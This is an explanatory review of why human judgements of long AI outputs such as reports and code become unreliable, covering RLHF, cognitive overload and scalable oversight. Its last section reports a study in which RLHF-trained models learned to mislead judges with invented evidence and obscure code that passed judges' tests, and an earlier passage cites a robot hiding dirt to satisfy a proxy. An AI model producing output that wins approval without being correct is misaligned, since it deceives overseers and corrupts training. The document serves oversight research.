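# Human feedback on large, complex outputs: why it becomes unreliable, and how the size of what is judged affects oversight

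## What people are asked to judge, and why size matters

In machine learning, human feedback means people's judgements of an AI system's output. Developers use it to train and test these systems. Someone reads a chatbot's answer, a summary or a research report and records a verdict, which the developer treats as evidence of quality. Researchers call this person a rater, annotator, labeller or reviewer; here, "judge" covers them all. This works well enough when the judge can take in the whole output. But current systems also write long reports and carry out long chains of actions. These can overload a judge by demanding more time, memory or attention than the judge has.

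### From a choice to a training signal

The best-known way to train on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes the usual method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a judge picks the better one. The developers use a large collection of these picks to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a small addition that lets it give a text a single numerical score. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

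The reward model scores those new answers in place of human judges, so the judges' errors can affect answers they never saw. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that the reward model learns what people approved of, and that a model in training can exploit any gap between that and what was actually good.

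RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert describes a newer method that replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Few long reports have such a check, so the judge remains hard to replace for them.

To get from picks to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the chance of a choice to the difference between two scores:

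$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of outputs A and B. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so about 73 out of 100 judgements should favour A. Training fits the scores to the judges' recorded choices. For each choice, the training procedure computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to that choice. With these scores, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B. The procedure adjusts the reward model to make the average penalty as small as it can.

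Only the difference between two reports' scores matters, and a difference of zero predicts that judges will split 50:50. If judges cannot digest two reports and pick at random, the best-fitting scores are therefore equal. The scores would also be equal if the judges had read every word and found the reports equally good, so we can't tell from the scores which of these happened.

Picking one output over another is ordinal feedback, which shows which output a judge prefers but not by how much. Cardinal feedback, such as a score or a price, also shows how much. Bradley–Terry training infers the size of the difference from how often judges prefer A to B, but Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that this frequency is a poor measure of importance. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice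 to dangerous advice. Both pairs produce choice rates near 100%, so they get the same difference in score. Real datasets also typically contain only one comparison per pair, so there is no frequency to observe.

Whitfill and Slocum give an example in which one model wins two prompts out of three by improvements worth 0.2 each, and its rival wins the third by fixing a medical error worth 100. Counting wins selects the first model, although the second adds more value overall. They prove more generally that no training method that receives only ordinal comparisons can always find the most preferred model, however many comparisons it receives.

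Their remedy is to ask judges how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They collected these prices from five judges on more than 25,000 pairs, and the judges reported spending roughly 6–10% longer than when they only picked the better answer. A model trained on the prices predicted held-out prices with 56% less squared error than a model trained on picks. This is decent evidence that the prices contain information that picks lack. But the payments were hypothetical and the outputs came from ordinary chatbot conversations, so we still don't know whether anyone can sensibly price a long report they have mostly not read.

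This objection to comparing two outputs is stronger when the outputs are long. A choice between two long reports provides only one bit of information, which doesn't show whether the judge was responding to a fatal error in one section or to nicer formatting throughout. Lambert also stresses that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives, and that all of the answers may be wrong.

Testing uses the same kind of comparison. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts from 44 occupations compared AI-made and human-made work without labels showing which was which. The tasks took a professional seven hours on average, and each comparison took more than an hour. Testing one model on 220 tasks, with nine comparisons per task, therefore takes about 2,000 hours of expert time. OpenAI, where the study originated, could pay for that, but most people who collect judgements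 cannot and have to decide what to leave unread.

### A 20,000-word report and thirty minutes

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as searches, calculations and file edits. Suppose an agent has taken 200 actions to write a 20,000-word report in 40 sections of 500 words each, and a judge has 30 minutes to say whether the report is good.

Reading the report once takes 83 minutes at an assumed 240 words a minute. In 30 minutes, the judge can read 7,200 words, or about 14 sections, with no time left to open a source, rerun a calculation or look at any of the 200 actions. If the judge had to compare it with a second report of the same length, they could read only half as much of each.

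Half an hour is not an unusually mean allowance. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three research reports, which comes to about a quarter of an hour for each. *ReportLogic* (2026) paid its judges the equivalent of $28 for every pair of reports they compared, on account of the effort. Even short texts take a while. The judges in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared pairs of stories of roughly 500 words on six dimensions, and their median times ran from 108 to 418 seconds a pair. At the faster of those paces, comparing two 40-section reports section by section would take 72 minutes; at the slower, more than four and a half hours. (The faster pace also implies more than 550 words a minute, well above the assumed reading speed, before any time for thought.)

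Length is the most visible difficulty here and the easiest to fix. If one of 40 sections contains a serious error and a judge reads 14 sections at random, the judge has a 35% chance of seeing the section with the error. Adding hours or judges raises that chance proportionally.

Other faults show up only when sections are compared. Section 6 may assume a growth rate that section 31 contradicts, even though each section is sound on its own. To notice this, the judge has to read both, and a judge who reads 14 of the 40 sections at random has about a 12% chance of doing so. Hiring three people to read a third of the report each does not help much, because the two sections may go to different readers. Connections between sections can also make a report look stronger than it is. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes an overall safety assessment, a verdict on whether an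 AI system is safe, that rests on four pieces of research with correlated uncertainties. Anyone who counts them as four independent supports will be overconfident. The same goes for a judge who counts four sections of the agent's report as separate evidence when they all rest on one bad dataset.

Extra reading time may not help a judge who doesn't know the field, because they can reread a false claim and still accept it. Casper and colleagues similarly separate mistakes caused by limited time, attention or care from people's poor performance on hard evaluation tasks. They class the first problem as tractable, meaning that better methods within RLHF could address it, and the second as fundamental, because it persists even with full information and extended time.

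Expert judges can be unreliable too. *DeepFact* (2026) recruited PhD-level experts, had AI systems write research reports on questions in areas where each expert had published, and asked the experts to judge individual claims. On claims with known answers, they were right 60.8% of the time. The researchers had picked claims that looked important and risky, so accuracy across a whole report is probably higher. Still, the experts made many errors even though they were judging single claims in their own specialties with a bonus at stake. Knowing the field reduces the work of checking a hard claim but doesn't eliminate it.

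### Three kinds of granularity

One way to judge a large output is to ask smaller questions about it. "Granularity" is the usual word for how finely a judgement is divided, and researchers use it for three different things: the size of the piece being judged, the number of criteria, and how fine the answer scale is.

The unit of judgement is the piece a judge assesses. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) arrange units on a spectrum from a single action, through a segment of behaviour and a whole episode, to the system's overall behaviour. For text, the spectrum runs from a word, through a sentence or reasoning step, to the complete answer. A judge could assess the agent's report as one unit, as 40 sections or as about a thousand sentences.

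A judge can also answer several questions about a report without splitting it up. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), annotators decided whether each report satisfied, partially satisfied or failed each of a long list of specific criteria. They made 3,695 such decisions on twelve reports, about 308 per report. *ReportLogic* collected fewer judgments per report, with a verdict on each of several dimensions and then one overall.

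Whatever unit people judge, the answer scale can be coarse or fine. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, note that well-known AI training projects have used scales of 3 to 19 points. In their own experiment, 39 people in Thailand answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, and the task was to predict a wider group's answers from those of a few people. When the answers were reduced to yes or no, a trained prediction method needed about as many people as simple averaging. It needed 44% fewer people with five points and 54% fewer with all eleven. A finer scale therefore helps when the method of combining answers uses the extra detail. Reward-model training often doesn't use it. Lambert describes early work that collected preferences on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to a binary signal.

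People already had opinions on these questions. A judge who has read a third of a report can rate it 7 out of 11 as easily as "good", and the finer scale may add no information.

The three settings also add different amounts of work for the judge. Judging 40 sections on five criteria requires 200 answers, so a judge with 30 minutes has nine seconds for each, including reading time. Moving from a two-point to a five-point scale adds no questions but makes each one a little harder to answer.

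### Agreement and accuracy

Judges agree when they give the same answer, and they are accurate when that answer matches the truth, or at least the verdict of a careful expert. Studies of long outputs mostly report agreement, because measuring accuracy requires a known right answer, and for a long report somebody has to establish one first. The 60.8% in *DeepFact*, however, is an accuracy figure.

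*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports agreement on a large scale. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts gave the same answer 71.4% of the time. *GDPval* found almost the same, 71%. Two judges who toss coins agree on half of all pairs, so researchers correct for chance with a statistic called kappa:

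$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance. With $p_e$ at one half, 71.4% becomes (0.714 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.428, which matches the figure in the study. Zero means no better than chance and one means perfect agreement. Kappa was higher for reports on law (0.503) than for reports on the arts (0.348).

The study attributes much of the remaining disagreement to ambiguous pairs, and the gap between law and arts is consistent with that explanation. But judges will also disagree if each takes in a different third of a long report, and an agreement figure alone can't be used to distinguish differences in taste from the effects of having too much to read.

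High agreement does not by itself show that judges are accurate. Suppose one report in each pair really is better, every judge picks it with the same probability $p$, and the judges err independently. They then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so 71.4% agreement corresponds to an accuracy of about 83%. This estimate doesn't hold if their errors are correlated. If every judge picks the longer report, agreement is 100%, but accuracy is only the share of pairs in which the longer report is better. Casper and colleagues warn that annotators' mistakes can correlate in this way. The instructions matter too. Annotators for *DRBench Pro* reached a kappa of 0.841, but they were told to judge what the report contained without using outside knowledge. Two attentive readers should agree on what a report contains, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the content is true.

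### Scalable oversight

Researchers had already raised the general problem a decade ago, when the standard examples were robots and video games. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) called it scalable oversight and illustrated it with an office-cleaning robot. The designers want the robot's work to please a user who spent a few hours inspecting it in detail, but nobody can spend those hours on every training example. Training therefore relies on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can satisfy that one by sweeping the mess under a rug. The problem was how to make the best use of limited oversight. One suggestion was to reveal the true reward in only a small share of training episodes and have the system learn which of the easier signals predict it, and when.

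The 2016 version assumes that careful inspection is slow but reliable, so someone who spends enough time will know whether the office is clean. Later uses of the term "scalable oversight" drop that assumption. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) names two situations in which human supervision fails to scale. The agent may act faster than a person can review its work, which is the 2016 problem, or it may work outside the reviewer's expertise, in which case more review time does not solve the problem. The term now covers methods for supervising AI systems in both situations, wherever people cannot reliably check the outputs without help.

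Many deployed systems avoid the problem by doing only a little work between human checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, which found that 74% rely primarily on human evaluation and 68% run for at most ten steps before someone intervenes. Under a ten-step limit, a person would check a 200-action run twenty times, whereas the judge of the 40-section report sees the agent's work only once, after the whole report is written.

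## How an overloaded judge decides

### What a judge can hold in mind

A judge can notice that section 6 of the agent's report contradicts section 31 only by remembering a growth rate, or writing it down, while reading the 12,000 words in between. Psychologists have measured how much people can hold in mind at once, mostly with far simpler material. George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) reviewed two kinds of experiment. In one, people could repeat back a list of about seven digits or words. In the other, people identified single tones by pitch, and made frequent mistakes when there were more than five or six tones to tell apart. The tone experiments tested judgement rather than memory, and they suggest that people may not be able to use every point on a long answer scale.

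In 2001, Nelson Cowan put the memory limit nearer four items when people can't rehearse or group them. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2023) cites a similar figure, three to four items, for visual attention. But an "item" is whatever a person treats as one thing. An experienced statistician might remember a flawed regression as one item, while a newcomer has to remember its parts, so a word count doesn't show whether a report exceeds a given judge's capacity.

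In John Sweller's work on cognitive load (1988), students who solved problems with a specified goal learned less about how the problems worked than students without one. Sweller argued that pursuing the goal used up capacity the students needed for learning. By analogy, a judge who is still working out what a section claims has less capacity left to check whether the claim is true.

Researchers who study information overload usually describe its effect on decisions as an inverted U, in which decisions improve with more information up to a point and then deteriorate. Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis describe this curve in *The Concept of Information Overload* (2004), a review of work in management, accounting, marketing and information systems. The falling half of the curve is disputed, so the curve is not a sound basis for setting a page limit. In 1974 Jacob Jacoby and colleagues counted how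 often shoppers picked the brand closest to their own stated ideal, and concluded that too much information made choices worse. But a random pick finds the best of four brands 25% of the time and the best of twelve only 8% of the time, so success can fall simply because there are more wrong options. J. Edward Russo re-examined the evidence that same year in *More Information Is Better*.

A judge is therefore likely to miss things in a long report, but we can't tell from this what verdict the judge will then give.

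### Mixing the evidence with a default

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, set out a simple model of that verdict. A person facing a hard question can't work out the best answer exactly. Thinking about it produces a noisy signal, which is right on average but may be off in either direction. The person also has a default, the answer they would give without any thought, and they mix the two:

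$$\text{answer} = w \times \text{signal} + (1 - w) \times \text{default}$$

The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. The noisier the signal, the smaller $w$ is, and more complex problems produce noisier signals.

Suppose a careful judge would put the probability that a report is sound at 0.9, and that the default is 0.5. With $w$ at 0.8, the average answer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. With $w$ at 0.3, it is 0.62. For a bad report that the careful judge would put at 0.1, the average answer with $w$ at 0.3 is 0.38. The gap between the two reports shrinks from 0.8 to 0.24. An overloaded judge therefore underrates good work and overrates bad work, without being generous or harsh overall.

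Leaning on a default can be a reasonable response to a poor signal. Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioral Attenuation*, derive the weight from Bayes's rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

$$w = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_a^2}$$

Here $\sigma_0^2$ is the prior variance, which is how much the person expects right answers to vary before thinking about the question, and $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of the noise in their thinking. $w$ is 0.8 when the noise variance is a quarter of the prior variance, and 0.3 when it is two and a third times as large as the prior variance.

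Instead of blending, a person might think the problem through with probability $w$ and otherwise answer at random around the default. Enke and Graeber accept both readings because both predict the same average answer.

The difference between blending and guessing matters a lot to someone who collects choices between two outputs. Suppose report A is better and careful judges pick it 90% of the time. A judge who blends their estimate with 50:50 will feel less sure about A but still pick it whenever their signal favours it, because blending never turns a lean towards A into a lean towards B, though noise in the signal can. A judge who answers at random 70% of the time, and carefully otherwise, picks A only 62% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two reports' scores then falls from 2.20 to 0.49, and the reward model learns that A is only slightly better.

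### Testing the model with balls and lotteries

Enke and Graeber tested the model online with more than 3,000 participants. In one task, a computer secretly chose between two bags, each holding 100 balls, some red and some blue. Participants knew how likely the computer was to choose each bag and how many balls of each colour each bag held. They saw one, three or five balls drawn from the chosen bag and stated the probability that it was bag A. Bayes's rule gives the right answer, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as agreement. In other tasks, participants put a dollar value on lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $20, and forecast the stock market.

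After each answer, participants reported how certain they were of it. A participant who had said 70% rated their certainty that the optimal guess lay between 69% and 71%. For lotteries, participants rated their certainty that their true valuation lay within 50 cents of the one they had given. Cognitive uncertainty is 100% minus this certainty, so someone who is 80% certain has a cognitive uncertainty of 20%. Participants expressed at least some doubt about 83% of the lottery valuations, 93% of the probability estimates and 97% of the stock forecasts.

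The more uncertainty participants reported, the less their answers changed when the correct answer changed. In the bag task, a 10-point rise in the correct probability raised answers by about 7 points among participants who reported no uncertainty and by about 5 points among those who reported 50%. When the correct answer was 90%, the fitted equation gives average answers of about 83% and 70% for these two groups. The default that best fitted the probability estimates was 0.52, close to 50:50. For lotteries it was about 0.4.

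Careless people clicking randomly on both questions would produce the same correlation. To test this explanation, Enke and Graeber split the answers into four groups by reported uncertainty. Responsiveness fell from each group to the next as uncertainty rose, even among people who all reported some doubt. Random clicking should not have produced this gradient.

They also made the problems harder. In one set of experiments, they replaced plain numbers with arithmetic, so participants read "(7×6/2 − 11)%" instead of "10%". This raised cognitive uncertainty by 45% for lotteries and 48% for probability estimates. In another set, they drew a probability at random from a known range instead of stating it, which left the best answer unchanged but raised uncertainty by 23% and 33%. Each time, answers moved closer to the middle.

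So complexity causes compression in these tasks. Enke and Graeber read the experiments as evidence that noisy thinking causes the compression, but they take no position on whether the noise acts directly or whether people hedge because they know they may be wrong. The difference is important for a developer who relies on human judges, because if hedging requires awareness, a judge who doesn't realise that they missed half the argument won't hedge. Enke and Graeber also say that they have no general theory of what makes a task complex or of what sets the default.

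With the bags used here, seeing a single blue ball should change a person's belief exactly as much as seeing two blue balls and one red, because a red ball cancels a blue one. Yet people respond more strongly to the single ball, and Enke and Graeber found that they are also less uncertain about it. The three balls take more work to combine. A long report with many points on both sides might similarly get a less extreme verdict than a short one with the same net evidence, though going from three balls to 20,000 words is a large extrapolation.

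### Does it happen outside probability puzzles?

Those results might only show that most people are bad at probability, so Enke and colleagues tested other kinds of decisions in a later study with 31 experiments, 8,200 participants and 89,000 decisions. To avoid picking tasks that suited their hypothesis, they took 20 of them from proposals by leading behavioural economists. The tasks included saving, working for a piece rate, voting and giving to charity. In each one, the researchers varied a single number that ought to matter, such as the interest rate or the wage, and measured how much decisions changed.

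In 93% of the main experiments, people who were more uncertain responded less to the number in the problem. The exceptions included a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose whether to cooperate. Enke and colleagues call this weaker response behavioural attenuation. On average, the response was a third weaker at 50% cognitive uncertainty than at zero. In every task with a known best answer, people on average responded too weakly. In the revised abstract, Enke and colleagues add that the size of the effect depends partly on how complex the problem is.

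Some of the tasks come fairly close to evaluating an output. In one, participants said how much society should pay for a vaccine, and the number of people it would save varied. Uncertain participants' answers responded 49% less to that number. In another, participants said how strongly they supported a policy given the inflation it would cause, and uncertain participants' answers responded 61% less to the inflation rate. This could be a problem for Whitfill and Slocum's proposal to collect prices instead of picks, because an overloaded judge may quote prices that are too close together.

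Enke and colleagues raised the financial stakes tenfold and saw no meaningful change in either attenuation or uncertainty. This is evidence that the limit is not mainly a lack of effort, at least in short tasks. A judge who is paid more to assess a 20,000-word report could spend more hours on it. Enke and colleagues also expected attenuation to shrink when people had to compare their decisions directly across several values of the number, but the evidence was mixed. A clear result would have been a good argument for showing judges two outputs together.

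### What sets the default

Economists call an even spread of belief over the answers to a question an ignorance prior. If people spread their belief evenly over whatever answers they see, each answer gets 50% when there are two and 25% when there are four, so the person who writes the question also chooses the default.

Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, tested this by dividing up the same question in different ways. In one experiment, participants estimated their chance of coming first in a random group of four. One version asked only about coming first or not, which gives a default of 50%. The other asked for the probability of each of the four ranks, which gives a default of 25%. People who saw two categories gave themselves a 38% chance of coming first, and people who saw four gave themselves 22%. The average person's chance is 25%, so only the two-category version makes people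 look far too confident.

We can estimate $w$ from these averages. The defaults differ by 25 points and the answers by 16, so the weight on the default is 16/25, or 0.64, which leaves 0.36 for what people believed. Solving 0.36 × belief + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.22 gives an underlying belief of about 17%. On this estimate, people were underconfident. Both versions give the same 17% because two averages always determine two unknowns, so their agreement isn't evidence for the method. Better evidence comes from Zihlmann's datasets, where beliefs corrected in this way predicted real outcomes and people's own behaviour better than the raw answers did.

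The calculation assumes that people put the same weight on the default in both versions. That may not be true, since filling in four probabilities takes more work than filling in one. But the category effect doesn't depend on this assumption. Zihlmann also found the effect in a ball-drawing task, among sports bettors, and in a German central bank survey of inflation expectations. It ranged from 3 points in the inflation survey to 16 in the ranking experiment.

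Enke and Graeber ran a similar test with mixed results. They increased the number of possible states from two to ten without changing the right answer, and expected people's answers to fall, especially among those who were uncertain. Answer categories can clearly move the default, but it may not equal exactly one divided by the number of categories.

Suppose the effect does carry over to judging reports, and a judge with $w$ at 0.3 would, after careful reading, put the chance of a serious error at 10%. If the options on the form are "serious error" and "no serious error", the default is 50% and the judge's answer is 38%. If they are "factual error", "calculation error", "reasoning error" and "no serious error", three of the four options involve an error, so the default for some error is 75% and the answer is 55.5%. Splitting the error option into three has moved the judge from thinking the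 report is probably fine to thinking it is probably faulty. The same pull toward the default can make estimates for separate parts add up to more than the estimate for the whole.

Defaults can also come from the material being judged. Enke and Graeber suggest that a conspicuous feature, such as an option in red type, might shape people's first reaction, which they then adjust. They didn't test this, but it would be a problem for comparisons of long outputs. Suppose overloaded judges choose the longer of two reports by default, and the shorter one is better. If they use this default 70% of the time and otherwise pick the better report 90% of the time, they choose the better report in only 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%, of cases. This reverses the training signal, whereas a 50:50 default would only weaken it.

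Some people lower their valuation of a complex option instead of moving it towards the middle. de Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues (2025), in *Caution in the Face of Complexity*, ran three experiments with 2,245 people. In one, participants valued two bets, one paying $30 if an event happened and the other paying $30 if it didn't. Participants had to combine pieces of evidence to work out the chances. Whatever the chances were, one of the bets had to be at least as good as a coin toss for $30. But participants valued the bets at $12.70 on average and the coin toss at $14.30. The shortfall disappeared in a version with the same computations but an easier concept.

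Shrinking beliefs towards 50:50 can't explain this, because a bet with a 50% chance should be worth as much as the coin toss. De Clippel and colleagues propose that people dislike not understanding what they are valuing. Their reanalysis of Enke and Graeber's lottery data found that moving from no uncertainty to complete uncertainty lowered valuations by about 27%, on top of the compression. The wording of the question may therefore affect how a judge rates a complicated report. The judge may drift towards 50% when asked how likely the report is to be correct, but value it low when asked what it is worth.

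### When complexity makes people overreact

Ba and colleagues found that people overreacted to evidence when a problem got harder, the opposite of what the shrinkage model predicts. They used the same kind of task, with balls drawn from bags, but varied the number of bags from two to eleven. With two bags, participants generally underreacted, as in earlier research. With three, most overreacted, and the overreaction grew as the number of bags increased. The experiments had 2,210 participants in total.

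Ba and colleagues use an investment to explain how this could happen. An asset is either good, with a 70% chance of rising in price, or bad, with a 30% chance, and both are equally likely at first. After the price rises, the probability that the asset is good should go from 50% to 70%, but people typically stop short. If there are also three intermediate types, with chances of 60%, 50% and 40%, each of the five types starts at 20%, and after a price rise the good type should reach only 28% (0.7 divided by the sum of the five chances, 2.5). But a price rise brings the good type to mind, and people concentrate on it and neglect the other four, which can push their answer above 28%. If they only shrank their answers towards an even spread, they would stay between 20% and 28%.

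Their model therefore has two stages. People first narrow their attention to the possibilities that best fit the evidence, then weigh these with noise, as in the shrinkage model. With two possibilities there is little to narrow, so the noise dominates. Ba and colleagues tracked where participants looked and found that they attended overwhelmingly to the best-fitting bag. When the researchers strained participants' mental resources more, overreaction increased but the estimated noise stayed the same. Noise alone accounted for essentially all the explainable variation with two bags but only 36% with three or more, where the two-stage model accounted for 92%.

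An experiment from Bonn produced a similar result with just two possibilities. In *Model Uncertainty*, Musolff and Zimmermann (2025) had participants estimate the value of fictitious companies. One of two formulas was correct, and a hint indicated which, but the hint was right only 65% of the time. If the indicated formula gives 80 and the other 40, the best estimate is 0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 40, or 66. Some participants saw both formulas' results, while the others had to calculate them.

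In the hard group, where participants had to calculate, 80% of estimates followed the favoured formula as if the hint were certain, compared with 59% in the easy group. Participants had to hold the mouse over a formula to see its details, which let the researchers time their attention. The easy group looked at the favoured formula for 2.6 seconds and the other for 1.5, while the hard group looked at them for 14.3 and 3.1 seconds. These participants had already solved both practice problems correctly, so they were able to do the calculation they skipped.

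Participants in the hard group were also more confident that their estimates were close to the best possible ones. They gave this a higher probability and, in a separate experiment, bet more money on it. Yet when Musolff and Zimmermann asked how likely the favoured formula was to be correct, both groups gave similar answers, around 70%. The hard group knew that the other formula might well be right but ignored it when setting a value.

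This contradicts Enke and Graeber's finding that complexity makes people less sure of themselves. Musolff and Zimmermann's explanation is that people judge their confidence within the simplified version of the problem they solved. Someone who worked through a single formula asks themselves whether they did the sums right, and forgets that it may have been the wrong formula. This seems plausible but incomplete because, as they acknowledge, their formal model doesn't explain why confidence should be higher within the simplified problem.

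The designs suggest that all of these results can hold at once because people drift towards the default when they can't get a clear answer from any part of the problem, and overreact when one part supplies an answer by itself. When Enke and Graeber hid a probability inside an arithmetic expression, participants who skipped the sum lacked a key number, and a guess near the middle was the obvious choice. In Bonn, skipping a formula halved the work and still left a definite answer. Participants with eleven bags could likewise ignore most of them and still have a favourite. Ba and colleagues' experiments support this explanation most directly, because they changed the number of possibilities within one kind of task. None of these studies varied both kinds of difficulty together, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

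### From lotteries to long reports

A 20,000-word report has many parts that a judge could base a whole verdict on. The judge can read a convincing summary and give the report 9 out of 10, or find one wrong date in a section they know well and reject the whole thing. Either verdict would be a confident overreaction to a small part of the evidence. The shrinkage model better fits a judge who reads 14 sections closely, can't tell how they fit together and gives the report 6 out of 10. The same judge might overreact to one report and give a middling score to another on the same afternoon.

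How often each happens is much harder to say. The experiments above mostly used lotteries, probability estimates and small economic decisions, with all the relevant information on the screen. The hard estimates in Bonn took about 49 seconds each. Someone judging a report has to find the evidence before weighing it, and overload harms their judgment largely because they never see some of that evidence. The formula can represent this as a noisier signal, but the experiments didn't measure how fast $w$ falls per thousand words. They also didn't train participants in the subject they were judging, whereas an expert reviewer would have that training.

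The participants may also have been unusually careful. Enke and Graeber used comprehension and attention checks to remove more than half of all prospective participants, and paid the rest well above the usual rate. Compression still appeared. A project with laxer checks could have both compression and a good deal of carelessness, which would make the labels even worse.

The direction of these effects is more likely than their size to carry over to judgments of large outputs. In dozens of tasks, people who found a decision harder responded less to the factors that should have determined it, and the same is probably true of people judging a long technical report. The 50:50 default is less certain to carry over, because it comes from questions about probability. A judge may start by assuming that a polished report is probably fine, in which case overload would raise the average rating instead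 of moving it to the middle.

Asking judges how sure they are helps only partly. In Enke and Graeber's data, people with more cognitive uncertainty gave answers further from the best one, but the correlations were modest, from 0.17 to 0.31 depending on the task. Confidence was a worse guide in the Bonn study, where people who had ignored a real possibility reported more confidence. However, the same participants gave sensible answers when the researchers asked them about it directly. So a reviewer who is confident that a report is good may still give a useful answer to a narrower question, such as how likely it is that the sections they skipped contain a serious error.

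## How much reviewers of AI outputs miss, with and without AI help

To measure how often people miss faults in AI outputs, researchers can plant errors, pick tasks that software can grade, or pay careful people to label each output without hurrying. They then show the outputs to ordinary judges and count misses, where a judge overlooks a fault, and false alarms, where a judge rejects a sound output or reports a fault that isn't there.

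A reviewer's miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects all outputs misses no faulty ones. Both mistakes damage training, because a miss marks a faulty output as good, a false alarm marks a good output as bad, and the developer then trains on those labels.

### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how much reviewers missed before and after a model was trained with RLHF, using two tasks. In the first, a language model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five judges, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,750 words, so a judge reading 240 words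 a minute could get through about a fifth of one. In the second task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests.

The judges approved 29.6% of the wrong programs before RLHF and 47.9% after it. For the passages, the share of wrong outputs they approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on this kind of task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one fitted to general chatbot preferences. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed.

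The false-alarm rate has to be estimated from the judges' overall error rate, which is an average of misses and false alarms, weighted by how many outputs were wrong and how many were right. For programs the model wrote before RLHF, the overall error rate was 31.3%, slightly above the miss rate, so the judges must have rejected at least 31% of the correct programs. By the same reasoning, they rejected roughly 40% of the correct answers about passages. These estimates are approximate because Wen and colleagues computed misses only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Some of the rejections reflected uncertainty, because a judge who reported 50% confidence counted as disagreeing with the model.

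With the task-specific reward model, the overall error rate on passages reached 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from choosing between two answers at random. A developer who trained on those verdicts would have pushed the model towards wrong answers, much as in the earlier example of judges who choose the longer report by default.

The judges tried at least as hard after RLHF. On programs, they spent slightly longer, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. But the outputs had changed. The arguments contained more convincing invented evidence and no longer switched sides halfway through. The wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges had to rely on their tests instead of following the code. One such program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. Before RLHF, the model's program for the same problem passed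 58.3% of the official tests, yet its error was much easier to find.

The programming result follows partly from the experiment's design. A pilot had shown that judges write about 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest official tests. Training on that reward teaches a model to write programs that pass the simple tests that judges write. Still, the reward correlated with real judges' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between one judge's verdicts and another's (0.63). The passage experiments are better evidence, because their reward models were based on real human judgements. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model misled judges far less often, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause.

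These were small models by the standards of 2024, so the exact percentages are specific to models of that period. But the increase came from the gap between approval and quality that Casper and colleagues warned about, which is not tied to model size.

### Tone as a substitute for checking

Judges who don't have time to check a text may go by its tone. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the effect of tone by instructing language models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in either an authoritative or a hesitant manner. Crowdworkers marked each text for several types of error, and the researchers labelled 300 examples for each type themselves to estimate the true error rates.

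The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors. Compared with texts written without any instruction about tone, the shortfall was larger for assertive texts and smaller for hesitant ones. According to the researchers' labels, the hesitant texts had fewer factual errors than the texts with no tone instruction, but the crowdworkers reported more errors in them.

This experiment doesn't yield a miss rate, because it compares the total number of errors reported with an estimate of the true total, and false alarms can offset misses in the reported total. The "experts" were also the study's designers. The direction of the effect is still believable, partly because a separate group also rated the overall quality of more assertive answers higher (a correlation of 0.68), though better answers may justify a more confident tone.

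Factual errors had surprisingly little influence on overall scores. Refusals to answer lowered scores the most, and judges can spot a refusal at a glance, whereas they have to look up a claim to find out that it is false. Fluency is even easier to notice, but fewer than 1% of outputs had grammar or spelling mistakes, so it could rarely help judges tell good outputs from bad.

First impressions also affected answers about specific faults. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a text that the same model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, which don't depend on the request. They seem to have decided that the text was bad and answered the other questions accordingly.

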